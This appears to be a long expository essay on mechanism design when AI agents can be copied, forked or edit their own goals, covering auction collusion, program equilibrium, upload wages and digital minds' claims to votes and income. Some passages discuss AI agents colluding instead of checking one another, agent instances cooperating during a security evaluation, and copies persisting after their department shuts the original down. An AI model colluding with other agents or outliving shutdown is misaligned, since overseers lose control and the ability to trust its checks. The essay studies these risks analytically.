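Kominers (2022) reports that even algorithms arbitrarily close to efficient can lose their entire worst-case guarantee once bidders can invest. The guarantee still holds if and only if one kind of harm to other bidders is small enough. Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues designed fast algorithms that avoid such harm when the auctioneer must fit items into limited space. These algorithms guarantee close to 100% of the best total for both allocation and investment.

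Yokoo and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another obstacle when participants can easily create extra names. It shows that an auction of several items cannot both fully protect against extra names and achieve the efficiency that these investment theorems require.

### Guarantees that need participants to reason badly

Some mechanisms are safe only because participants don't work out how to exploit them. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a regulator who pays people to choose a sustainable option and estimates from their past choices how much each needs. Someone who already prefers the sustainable option can get larger payments by posing as reluctant. But to do this she sometimes has to choose the option she likes less, which limits how much she can gain.

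The analysis models a boundedly rational person who adopts one false profile and makes choices that fit it. A more capable agent might pose as reluctant only when doing so would most increase its later payments, and otherwise choose what it likes. A limit calculated for the simpler strategy might then be too low.

Copying makes this worse because many agents can share the cost of finding a good manipulation. Suppose a market lets each participant gain $5 by lying, but finding the right lie takes $200 worth of computing. A single participant won't bother, but an operator with 1,000 copies in similar markets can pay the $200 once and gain $5,000. Similarly, a mechanism that limits the gain from lying to a small amount may keep people honest, but an operator with many copies can collect that amount many times.

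Better reasoning doesn't weaken a dominant-strategy guarantee in this way. In a single second-price auction, an agent can't find a better bid than its true value, because none exists. Better reasoning can help, since a capable agent can work this out from the rules, whereas Kolumbus and Nisan's losing agents never learned it by trial and error.

However, the proof covers only the moves that the mechanism designer included in the model. More capable agents will be better at finding moves outside the model, such as using extra names, making side payments and visibly changing their own goals.

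### Should an edited preference count?

Whether a result is efficient depends on participants' preferences, so efficiency becomes ambiguous when an agent can edit its own. Suppose that instead of buying the upgrade, Ada's agent edits itself for free to value the item at $12. It outbids Ben and pays $8. The total value of the result rises from $8 to $12 if measured by the agent's new preferences, but falls to $6 if measured by its old ones. The auctioneer can't tell from the $12 bid whether the agent has become more productive or merely wants the item more.

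Everitt and colleagues judge an agent's performance by its initial utility function, assuming that this captures what its designers want. This makes sense if the agent is only a tool, because Ada gains nothing when her agent wants the item more. It is harder to defend if the agent's own welfare matters, because losing the item then leaves the edited agent worse off than before. People's preferences usually count even if they acquired them on purpose. For example, someone who has learned to love playing the piano benefits more from owning one.

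But counting every edited preference rewards participants for making themselves harder to satisfy. In an auction, they at least have to pay for what they want. Suppose instead that two agents with equal needs share 100 hours of computing time in proportion to need. If one doubles its need, it gets 67 hours and the other gets 33, although the other's need hasn't changed. If the second agent then doubles its need too, each gets 50 hours again, and both are less satisfied than when they started.

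The organiser could remove this incentive by using the needs that agents had on a fixed date, before they knew the rule. But an agent whose work later became more demanding would get too little. An agent created after that date would have no earlier needs to use, and an operator could create one with enormous needs from the start.

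## When do copies act as one player?

An operator can change what an auction charges by editing an agent's goals, or by running two copies and having them stop competing. Suppose two copies of an agent could each use a server sold in a second-price auction. They have different jobs, so the server is worth $10 to the first and $9 to the second, and the best outside bidder values it at $4. If the copies compete, the first wins and pays $9, but if the second stays out, the first pays only $4.

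Whether the seller loses anything depends on whom the copies serve. If both work for Ada, the seller loses nothing, because Ada is one customer and would have paid the same $4 with a single agent. But if one works for Ada and the other for Ben, they have formed a *bidding ring*, a group of bidders who agree not to compete, and the seller loses $5 that competition would have brought.

Copies could also bid for themselves, for example because each pays for its own computing and wants to keep running. They are then rivals even if their code is identical. Forks are harder to classify because they start with the same goals, but those goals may later diverge slightly or a great deal.

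### Where one agent ends

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI designers have to decide where one agent ends and the next begins. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars of the same make can look like one large system, because the manufacturer updates all their software together using data from the whole fleet. But a buyer may expect her own car to put her safety first and keep her location private, and may not buy it otherwise. Conitzer cites research suggesting that "selfish" cars could prevent more deaths overall, because more people would adopt the safer technology.

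The designer can draw the boundary separately for goals and for information. Cars can share all their data while each serves its own occupants, or pursue a common goal while keeping their data apart. The same choice applies to a single car over time. When its owner sells it, the manufacturer can erase its memory, or keep the memory and have the car serve the new owner.

An auctioneer therefore can't count players by inspecting software. Two cars that share all their data but serve different owners are two bidders, even though each has access to what the other's owner is willing to pay. An operator may also present her agents differently to suit the rules, as separate participants in a vote but as one in an auction.

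### Shared goals

Copies that want the same outcome need no contract. If both work for Ada, the copy with the $9 job stays out of the auction because it wants Ada to pay as little as possible. They only have to find out which has the better job.

Forks that almost agree can do much worse than forks that fully agree. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes two agents that each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent cares mainly about the quality of the service, but slightly prefers to supply the lower-quality part. Both agents get points equal to the quality of the service, and the one that supplied the lower quality gets 22 more. If they tie, each gets 11 more.

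If both choose 100, each gets 111 points. But if one agent drops to 90, it gets 112 and the other gets 90. The other then does best by dropping to 80, and the undercutting continues. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 11 points each. Exact copies that cared only about the service would both have chosen 100. A small drift in goals can therefore cause a large loss, so an operator can't tell how well two forks will work together from the similarity of their goals alone.

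### Expecting a copy to choose as you do

Copies with separate interests might cooperate because each expects the other to think as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of reputation, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. A player normally gets more by defecting, but an agent that faces an exact copy in the same situation might reason that the copy will decide as it does. It is then choosing between 1 and 0, so it should cooperate.

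*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It quotes a later version by Howard that compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same arithmetic problem. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*.

Philosophers disagree about whether this argument for cooperating with a copy is sound. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges each choice by how well it should expect to do given that it has made that choice. Cooperating is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so the agent should cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only what its choice brings about. Its choice has no effect on the copy's, so it should defect.

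For an evidential reasoner, the match doesn't have to be perfect. If a fork makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m*, the agent expects

*m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1

from cooperating and 2(1 − *m*) from defecting. Cooperating is better if *m* is above three quarters, so evidential reasoners stop cooperating once they have drifted far enough apart.

Conitzer has argued against both theories. His 2019 paper mentions a puzzle about memory loss in which evidential reasoning leads to a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The later slides give an example, devised with Caspar Oesterheld, in which causal reasoners lose money on average. There are two boxes, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time puts $3 in each box it expects the agent not to choose. The agent may pay $1 to open one box. A causal reasoner thinks that the money is already in place and that at least one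 box has at least a 50% chance of containing it. That makes the box worth at least $1.50, so the agent pays. But the box it picks is empty 75% of the time, so it gets back an average of 75 cents for its $1. Anyone with a copy of the agent could be such a predictor.

The dispute matters less when one party writes the program for all the copies. If two cars of the same make meet on a narrow road, both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively, although each would gain by being the only aggressive one. Conitzer points out that under all of these theories, the manufacturer can choose for both cars and make them defensive. The theories imply different choices when each owner can change her own car.

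Causal and evidential reasoning also give different advice in auctions. The proof that a second-price auction is strategy-proof holds the other bids fixed, as a causal reasoner would. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents are exact copies that both value the server at $10, and they know that the best outside bid is $4. If both bid $10, they tie, and the winner pays $10 and gains nothing. If each expects the other to bid the same amount as it does, both prefer to bid $5. Each then wins half the time and gains $2.50 on average. Truthful bidding is therefore no longer best for evidential reasoners who face their own copies. The copies can do this without exchanging messages, so the seller would find no agreement to prosecute.

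### Reading each other's code

Software agents can also cooperate by inspecting each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player in a prisoner's dilemma submit a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Ada and Ben both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 1. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program defects, and he gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium even if they play only once. Howard and McAfee had described the same kind of program in the 1980s.

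Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games. If players could reach a result with independently chosen strategies, and it gives each player at least as much as she could secure when the others try to minimize her payoff, then some set of programs makes that result an equilibrium. The programs can do this by punishing anyone who submits a different text.

These programs are very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a comment in the code can break the match. If Ben's operator adds a note for human readers that has no effect on how the program runs, both programs defect and both players get 0. The programs also defect against a fork that has exactly the same goals if its code differs at all.

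*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier program. With a small probability ε, say 5%, it cooperates regardless of its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent, so the chain has an average of 20 levels. Every level above then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation from this one only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.10 on average instead of 1. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with simulated rounds in place of real ones. Comments in the opponent's code make no difference, because the program responds only to what its opponent does.

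Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead of simulations. Their program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and a theorem in logic ensures that two such programs find the proof, even if written in different languages. However, simulating a large neural network only requires running it, while proving what it will do may be impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

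Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others 95% of the time, every simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation they run. The programs can then sustain any result that gives every player strictly more than she could secure on her own, and players can use the shared list to coordinate their choices. Without such a list, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

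All these methods fail if an operator shows one program and runs another. Attested hardware could prevent that, but agents will often know only part of each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model this partial knowledge by giving each program probabilities for what its opponent might be. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

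Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger because AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. They suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about each other. An auctioneer has the same reason to keep bidders from inspecting one another's code.

### Recognising one's own kind

Agents may not need to see any code if they can recognise their own kind another way. Levine and Pesendorfer (2001), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, study a population whose members usually imitate a strategy already in use and very rarely invent a new one. Before two players meet, each gets a signal about the other's strategy. If the signals always show whether the other player uses the same strategy, the population fully cooperates in the long run, because a strategy that cooperates with its own kind and punishes all others does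 better than any rival it competes with for imitators. Noisy signals reduce cooperation, and with very poor ones everybody defects.

Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, call these *self-referential games* and calculate how good the signals have to be. In their example, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Players follow a code that tells them to cooperate unless they see a warning. The warning appears with probability *p* if the other player follows the same code, and with a higher probability *q* if he doesn't. A player who follows the code expects 5 − 4*p*, and one who always defects expects 6 − 5*q*. Following the code is better if

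*q* > 1/5 + 4*p*/5.

The signal has to expose only 20% of cheats if it gives no false alarms, but 28% if it also flags 10% of honest partners.

Repetition makes cooperation easier still. With no false alarms, exposing 10% of cheats is enough to sustain cooperation when the same two players meet twice, and about 2.4% is enough when they meet ten times. A player who plans to cheat in the last round may be exposed before the first round and so lose the benefit of cooperation in every round. Copies that deal with each other regularly might therefore cooperate even if they are bad at recognising one another.

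### Telling a model that it faces itself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players. With two players, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player. The pair therefore earns the most if both contribute everything, but each player maximizes its own points by contributing nothing.

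The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The instructions told some models only that they faced another AI agent, and falsely told the others that they faced themselves. The instructions also asked each model to put the common good first, asked it to put its own score first, or did neither. Each combination of instructions ran for 100 games. The second study reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they faced, and no longer asked for their reasoning.

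The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it thought it was playing against itself.

| Model | Study 1, both told to put the common good first | Study 1, both told to put own score first | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
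| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models with selfish instructions became more generous towards a supposed copy, and models with cooperative instructions became less generous. The largest difference for any combination of instructions was about 4 points out of 10. In the second study, most differences were below 1 point and several changed direction, so the wording and the reminders seem to have mattered at least as much as the opponent's supposed identity.

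Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of the same model with the same instructions played together for 50 games per condition. When told that they faced themselves, instances of Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more, whereas the first study had found a small decrease. Selfish instances of Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but selfish instances of Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Of the 12 comparisons, 7 were statistically significant.

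The results show that a model's beliefs about its opponent can affect how much it cooperates, but they don't let us predict the direction. Long and Teplica tested only four models, in a game with nothing at stake, and the models couldn't talk to each other. None of the instructions told the copies that they served the same principal, which would matter most in an auction. Agents that can exchange messages can coordinate much more. In August 2026, METR described large numbers of OpenAI agent instances working together during a security evaluation. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of these instances ended their own runs to get information for others.

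### Why a safe auction can still have a ring

In the opening example, the copy that values the server at $9 gains nothing itself by bidding low, because it loses the auction either way. But its low bid saves the other copy $5. If the winner gives the losing copy $2 of that, both are better off. Strategy-proofness means that no bidder can gain by lying alone, but it doesn't stop two bidders from changing their bids together and sharing the gain.

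Sybil-proofness doesn't prevent rings either, because it only stops one bidder from gaining by acting as several. This covers copies that serve a single principal. In a false-name-proof auction, Ada can't get a better deal by sending ten copies than by sending one truthful bid. But if Ada and Ben send one copy each, neither uses an extra name, and the two copies can still form a ring and bid as one.

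In a VCG auction, even bidders who should lose can win by colluding. Suppose two servers are for sale. One bidder offers $10 for the pair, and two copies with separate owners each want one server and value it at $4. The copies lose if they bid truthfully, but if each bids $10, both win and pay nothing, just as when Ben used two names. Here the copies really are two separate bidders, so even a perfect register of bidders would not prevent the collusion.

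A seller can make rings less stable by switching from a second-price to a first-price auction. In the second-price auction, the $9 copy has no reason to betray the ring, because it would have to bid more than $10 to win and would then pay $10 for a server worth $9 to it. In a first-price auction, the ring's chosen winner would bid just over $4, so the other copy could win the server by bidding $5 and gain $4. Strangers might not trust each other enough to form such a ring, but copies need less trust if they share a goal, can read each other's code or expect each other to choose alike.

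### The price of resisting coalitions

The seller can remove the ring's discount altogether only if no bidder's price depends on what anyone else bids. Otherwise, a bidder who can lower another's price at no cost to herself could do so, and the two could share the savings. The simplest such rule is a fixed price, but then the seller no longer learns from the bids how much the server is worth. If she sets the price at $7, she earns $3 more from the ring than before but $2 less than she did from honest rivals, and if she sets it at $11, nobody buys.

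A fixed price still leaves some gain from collusion. At $7, both copies want the server, so the seller has to draw lots. If the copies agree that only the one that values the server at $10 will apply, their combined gain rises from an average of $2.50 to $3. The seller has little reason to object, since she still receives $7 and the server goes to the copy that values it more. To prevent even this collusion, she would have to choose one bidder in advance and offer the server to nobody else, although another bidder might value it far more.

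A milder remedy is a second-price auction with a minimum price. With a minimum of $7, the ring pays $7 instead of $4, and honest rivals still pay $9. But suppose that on days when the copies don't appear, the only bidders value the server at $4 and $3. The seller would earn $3 on those days without the minimum, but with it the server stays idle and the $4 of value to the higher bidder is lost. The minimum earns her more only if the ring turns up on more than half of all days.

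The seller can also hide who is bidding, which makes it harder for copies to recognise each other, read each other's code or arrange payments. This doesn't help when one principal instructs all the copies before the auction. It also may not help if one popular model does most of the bidding, because each copy can then guess that its rivals are copies too.

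## Who may make copies, and who bears the cost?

In the auction with two copies, somebody had made both before the bidding began. Over a longer period, the rules also affect the number of copies, because people make more when copying is profitable. For example, if every participant gets the same payment, making a copy earns a second payment. Checks for false names don't prevent this, because the copy is a real participant.

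### Wages when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what free copying would do to wages. He imagined *uploads*, computer models of particular people's brains that are detailed enough to behave as those people would. Uploads are hypothetical persons, quite unlike today's software agents. Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

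His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without a job or possessions while she kept hers. She might well agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what the copy could earn. If lawyers earn enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

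Suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and pay falls by $1,000 for every 100 lawyers who join them. A copy needs $10,000 a year for electricity and loan repayments. One upload thinks life is worth living with another $5,000 to spend, so she will agree to more copies as long as each can earn over $15,000. Pay falls to that level when there are 9,500 lawyers. If the human lawyers can't live on $15,000, all 9,500 will be copies. Another upload, who wants $30,000 to spend, will stop agreeing to copies once pay drops below $40,000. The wage therefore depends on the capable workers who will accept the least, and even a few of them can lower it for everyone because they can be copied.

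Clients save $85 million a year on the work they already bought, and gain about $361 million from work that used to be too expensive. The human lawyers lose at most the $100 million they used to earn. Hanson concluded that everyone could end up better off, for instance if workers owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads. Otherwise, he preferred to tax copies and compensate the losers rather than ban copies. He admitted that governments often fail to arrange such deals, and that if each copy counts as a person, this tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

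The wage falls this far only if anyone can make copies. If a single family of copies controlled all copying, it would do best to stop at 4,250 copies. Pay would then be $57,500, with the human lawyers still working. Hanson expected some families to centralise copying decisions to control prices, and his argument requires enough willing uploads that they can't all conspire to keep wages up.

Copies also need hardware. If there is only enough for 3,000 copies, pay settles at $70,000 and the 1,000 human lawyers keep working. But the copies bid against each other for hardware until each has only $5,000 left to spend, and the other $65,000 goes to the hardware's owners and the electricity company. Scarce hardware protects human wages somewhat but doesn't leave the copies better off.

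Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect such a shortage to be temporary, because manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, until natural resources limit them. Wages could then fall towards the cost of running one more mind, which might be too little for humans to survive on.

### Why wages might hold up

More workers also produce more goods and ideas, and wages have risen over the last few centuries while the population grew. Hanson accepted this, but argued that uploads could multiply much faster than people because they need no upbringing. Their number could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and lenders would finance it. If total wealth grew more slowly than the number of uploads, the average worker would become poorer. His argument depends on these two growth rates, and nobody has measured either for uploads.

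Copies may also be poor substitutes for the workers they compete with, because much of a job has to be learned from co-workers. Early uploads would also have no ordinary bodies, so Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A large family of copies would think alike, which is a disadvantage in creative work but could be an advantage in contract law, because clients would know what to expect.

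Another objection is that few people would want copies of themselves to live in poverty. Hanson replied that selection would work against those who refused to make such copies. Uploads willing to work for little would soon make up most of the population, and lenders would seek them out because they were the most likely to repay. Uploads who made copies just to have many would also lose out in the long run, because they would run short of money. Low wages would not make everyone poor, either. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson as saying that someone who limited her copying might turn a small fortune into an enormous one and leave a few very rich descendants.

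The assumption that uploads would arrive before human-level AI has held up worst. Capable software agents now exist, but uploads don't. Part of the argument still applies to these agents in a simpler form, because an agent that wants nothing for itself can work for just the cost of running it. If anyone can run a model, competition between operators should push the price of its work towards that cost. If one company controls the model, it can charge more, much as Hanson expected sellers of trained uploads to charge enough to recover the cost of training them.

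### A payment and a vote for everyone

Copies that support themselves lower wages only for workers they compete with, but copies entitled to an equal share of something affect everyone else who has a share. Suppose a country of one million people pays each of them a basic income of $12,000 a year, at a total cost of $12 billion. It then extends the payment to digital minds, which cost $1,000 a year to run. If the budget is fixed, making more of them is profitable until there are 12 million recipients and each gets $1,000, which is enough to run a digital mind but not enough for a human to live on.

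Shulman and Bostrom point out that unequal payments may not help. The $12,000 that can support one human for a year could instead support twelve digital minds, so a government that spends money where it does the most good would favor the digital minds. Human population growth could also exhaust the budget, but only over a very long time.

Votes are cheaper to obtain, because a voter only has to exist on election day. At the same rate, running a million copies for one day would cost about $2.7 million. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society has to regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote. Sybil-proof voting rules don't resolve this choice, because they take the list of genuine voters as given.

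A country could avoid these problems by reserving votes and payments for humans. Shulman and Bostrom discuss possible justifications, such as the common view that communities may favour their own members. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to defend oppressing other humans, and that digital minds who work alongside us may belong to our communities more than strangers abroad do. They suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably limit how many they could make.

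*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two problems. The first is that a single digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human because it benefits more from the same resources. The second is that many digital minds might have ordinary claims that add up to a very large one. Limits on copying address only the second problem.

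Today's agents have no votes or income of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that digital people will have no legal rights by default. It gives reasons for letting them hold property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take power.

Copies of present-day agents can still draw on public money by using someone else's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers an agent that works for a government department and copies itself onto other machines. The copies could carry on after the department shut down the original and lodge claims or draw public funds in the department's name, with no identifiable person responsible. The department needs a way to cancel the copies' authority, but it doesn't need to decide how many votes they should have.

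### Four rules for making copies

For minds that have claims of their own, Shulman and Bostrom mention three rules: a quota, a bond the maker must post, and a vote the maker must share with her copies. A society could also make new copies wait before they qualify for anything. The rules differ in how much a maker can still gain and in how they treat copies that did not choose to exist. In the basic-income example, if the payment stays at $12,000, each additional copy receives $11,000 a year more than it costs to run.

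A quota limits how many copies can make claims, but it makes each permit valuable. Someone who gets a free permit can profit if she can take the copy's income. If the government auctions the permits, it collects most of that profit. Some makers will ignore the quota. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might be given less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them. This should discourage a maker who wants votes, but it takes rights away from copies that did nothing wrong. Fining the maker would be fairer, if someone can find her and she can pay.

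A bond, or endowment, of $20,000 at 5% interest covers a copy's running cost of $1,000 a year indefinitely, so the copy can afford to turn down bad work. Requiring a bond would forbid copies that start life in debt, as those of Hanson's lawyer could, and investors who could no longer recover their money from a copy's wages would pay for fewer copies. If the copy also receives the full basic income, the maker would have to provide $240,000 to cover the cost to everyone else. The $20,000 is enough only if the government stops paying people who have other means of support. The bond also does little to protect elections, because a rich maker can gain votes by paying the bonds for more copies.

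A ten-year waiting period would prevent anyone from winning an election by starting a million copies on election day. But a patient maker still profits from the basic income, because she spends $10,000 on a copy during the wait and then gains $11,000 every year. The wait can also be very hard on the copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect that older minds will often be deleted and replaced with better ones because of economic pressure, so many copies might never live long enough to qualify. They also think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans. To a mind running 1,000 times faster, a ten-year wait would feel like 10,000 years.

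Dividing one share among a maker and her copies removes the gain from copying, just as the proportional rule removes the gain from splitting a contribution between names. But dividing the share equally rewards copying within the family. Suppose Ada is an upload who makes one copy, and each of them has half a vote. If the copy then makes a copy of its own and all three divide the vote equally, the two copies together have two thirds of it. To prevent this, each member must divide only its own share with the copies it makes, which leaves Ada with half a vote and the other two with a quarter each.

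This rule also endangers anyone whose mind can be stolen. Hanson worried that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions of enslaved copies from it. If all of them shared the upload's vote, she would lose nearly all of her political influence. The rule should therefore reduce the share of whoever makes the copies, even when the maker isn't the person copied. But the thief has only one vote to divide among millions of victims, so the copies would still have almost no say.

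Sharing seems better suited to votes than to income. Having a twelfth of a vote leaves a copy with little influence, but it may not survive on a twelfth of an income that was barely enough for one. An endowment keeps a copy alive but lets its maker buy votes by funding more copies. A society could use both methods by having copies share a vote and giving each its own endowment.

None of the four rules ensures that a copy has a good life. Hanson's lawyer decides for her copy, which will probably agree with her because it starts out with her values. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough, because one unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough, since the firms and states that make them may not care about them the way parents care about their children.

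### Who owes the debts after a fork?

A participant who forks may already own property and owe money. This rarely matters for today's agents, because their operators own the property and owe the money. It would matter for uploads, or for any agents that held property in their own names.

Suppose such an agent has $1,000 and owes a lender $800. If it could divide these between two branches however it liked, one would take the money and the other the debt. The branch with the debt could then declare bankruptcy or delete itself, and if both had the same goals, neither would mind. Arbel and colleagues note that the twins Anna and Betty could do much the same if they shared their goals, because Anna could give Betty all her property to keep courts from seizing it, which lawyers call a fraudulent transfer.

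Dividing the money and debt equally between the branches doesn't solve the problem. An agent with $1,000 and a debt of $800 has $200 more than it owes. If it forked, each branch would start with $500 and a debt of $400. The branches could then bet all their money against each other on a coin toss. The winner would have $1,000, repay its $400 and keep $600. The loser would have nothing, so the lender would lose the other $400.

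If each branch remains liable for the whole $800, the lender is protected because it can collect the full amount from the winner. Hanson considered a similar rule for misconduct that would make all copies liable for what any one of them does. He thought it workable but perhaps not ideal, and suggested that families could buy insurance against each other's fines.

If the branches also shared all later debts, one of them could borrow money, spend it and leave the others to repay it. It therefore seems better for the branches to share only the debts from before the fork, unless they agree to share more. Hanson suggested that lenders could lend to a whole family, or refuse to lend to any copy if another member of its family had deliberately defaulted.

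Contracts need similar treatment. If a lawyer copies herself, a client who hired one lawyer shouldn't have to pay two, so in Hanson's example the original keeps the job. But the copy also knows the client's secrets, so any promise the lawyer made to keep them should bind both. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property. They add that the law might have to limit an instance's right to sell its skills and knowledge, because if buyers could copy them, nobody would have much reason to pay for training.

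Shared liability works only where a court can reach the copies. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a warning about companies run by algorithms, which in some places take as little as an hour and $70 to set up. If such a company has copies in three jurisdictions, seizing one copy's assets has no effect on the others.

### How many participants should there be?

Even a designer who could control all copying would have to decide how many participants there should be. When the number of participants is fixed, maximising total welfare also maximises average welfare, because the total is just the average multiplied by that number. When the rules can create participants, the two goals can lead to very different results.

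Suppose there are 100 units of computing power to share equally among *n* participants. A participant with *r* units has welfare √*r* − 1, so its life is worth living only if it gets more than one unit. Total welfare is

*n*(√(100/*n*) − 1) = 10√*n* − *n*,

which is largest when *n* is 25. Each participant then has four units and a welfare of 1, for a total of 25. Average welfare is largest with a single participant, who has all 100 units and a welfare of 9. If anyone can make copies as long as their lives are worth living, the number rises towards 100, where everyone's welfare is zero. Free copying can therefore go too far even by the standard of total welfare, because whoever makes a copy ignores what the others lose.

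Each goal can also lead to conclusions that most people would reject. Maximising the total can mean replacing a few excellent lives with a great many that are barely worth living. Maximising the average can justify creating a miserable participant if everyone else is even more miserable. If deleting a participant were not bad in itself, both goals could also justify deletions. A designer with 100 participants could raise the total by deleting 75 of them and the average by deleting 99.

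Some philosophers hold that we have duties only to people who will exist whatever we choose. With ten existing participants, each has a welfare of about 2.2, and adding 15 more would reduce that to 1, so on this view the designer should add nobody. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version would also give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it. Milder versions give extra weight to those who already exist, or treat preventing bad lives as more important than creating good ones.

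"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise for a future in which digital minds produce enormous wealth. If humans kept 0.01% of all resources and the rest went to digital minds that benefit far more from them, total welfare would be about 99.99% of its maximum. Humans might still find this at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because even their small share would be worth far more than all of today's wealth. The harder problem is making sure that neither side later takes the other's share.

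The total also depends on whether exact copies count separately. Bostrom and Shulman believe that, other things being equal, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. In their earlier paper, they left open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A designer who counts people could get a different total from one who counts experiences, even if they agree on how well each copy is doing.
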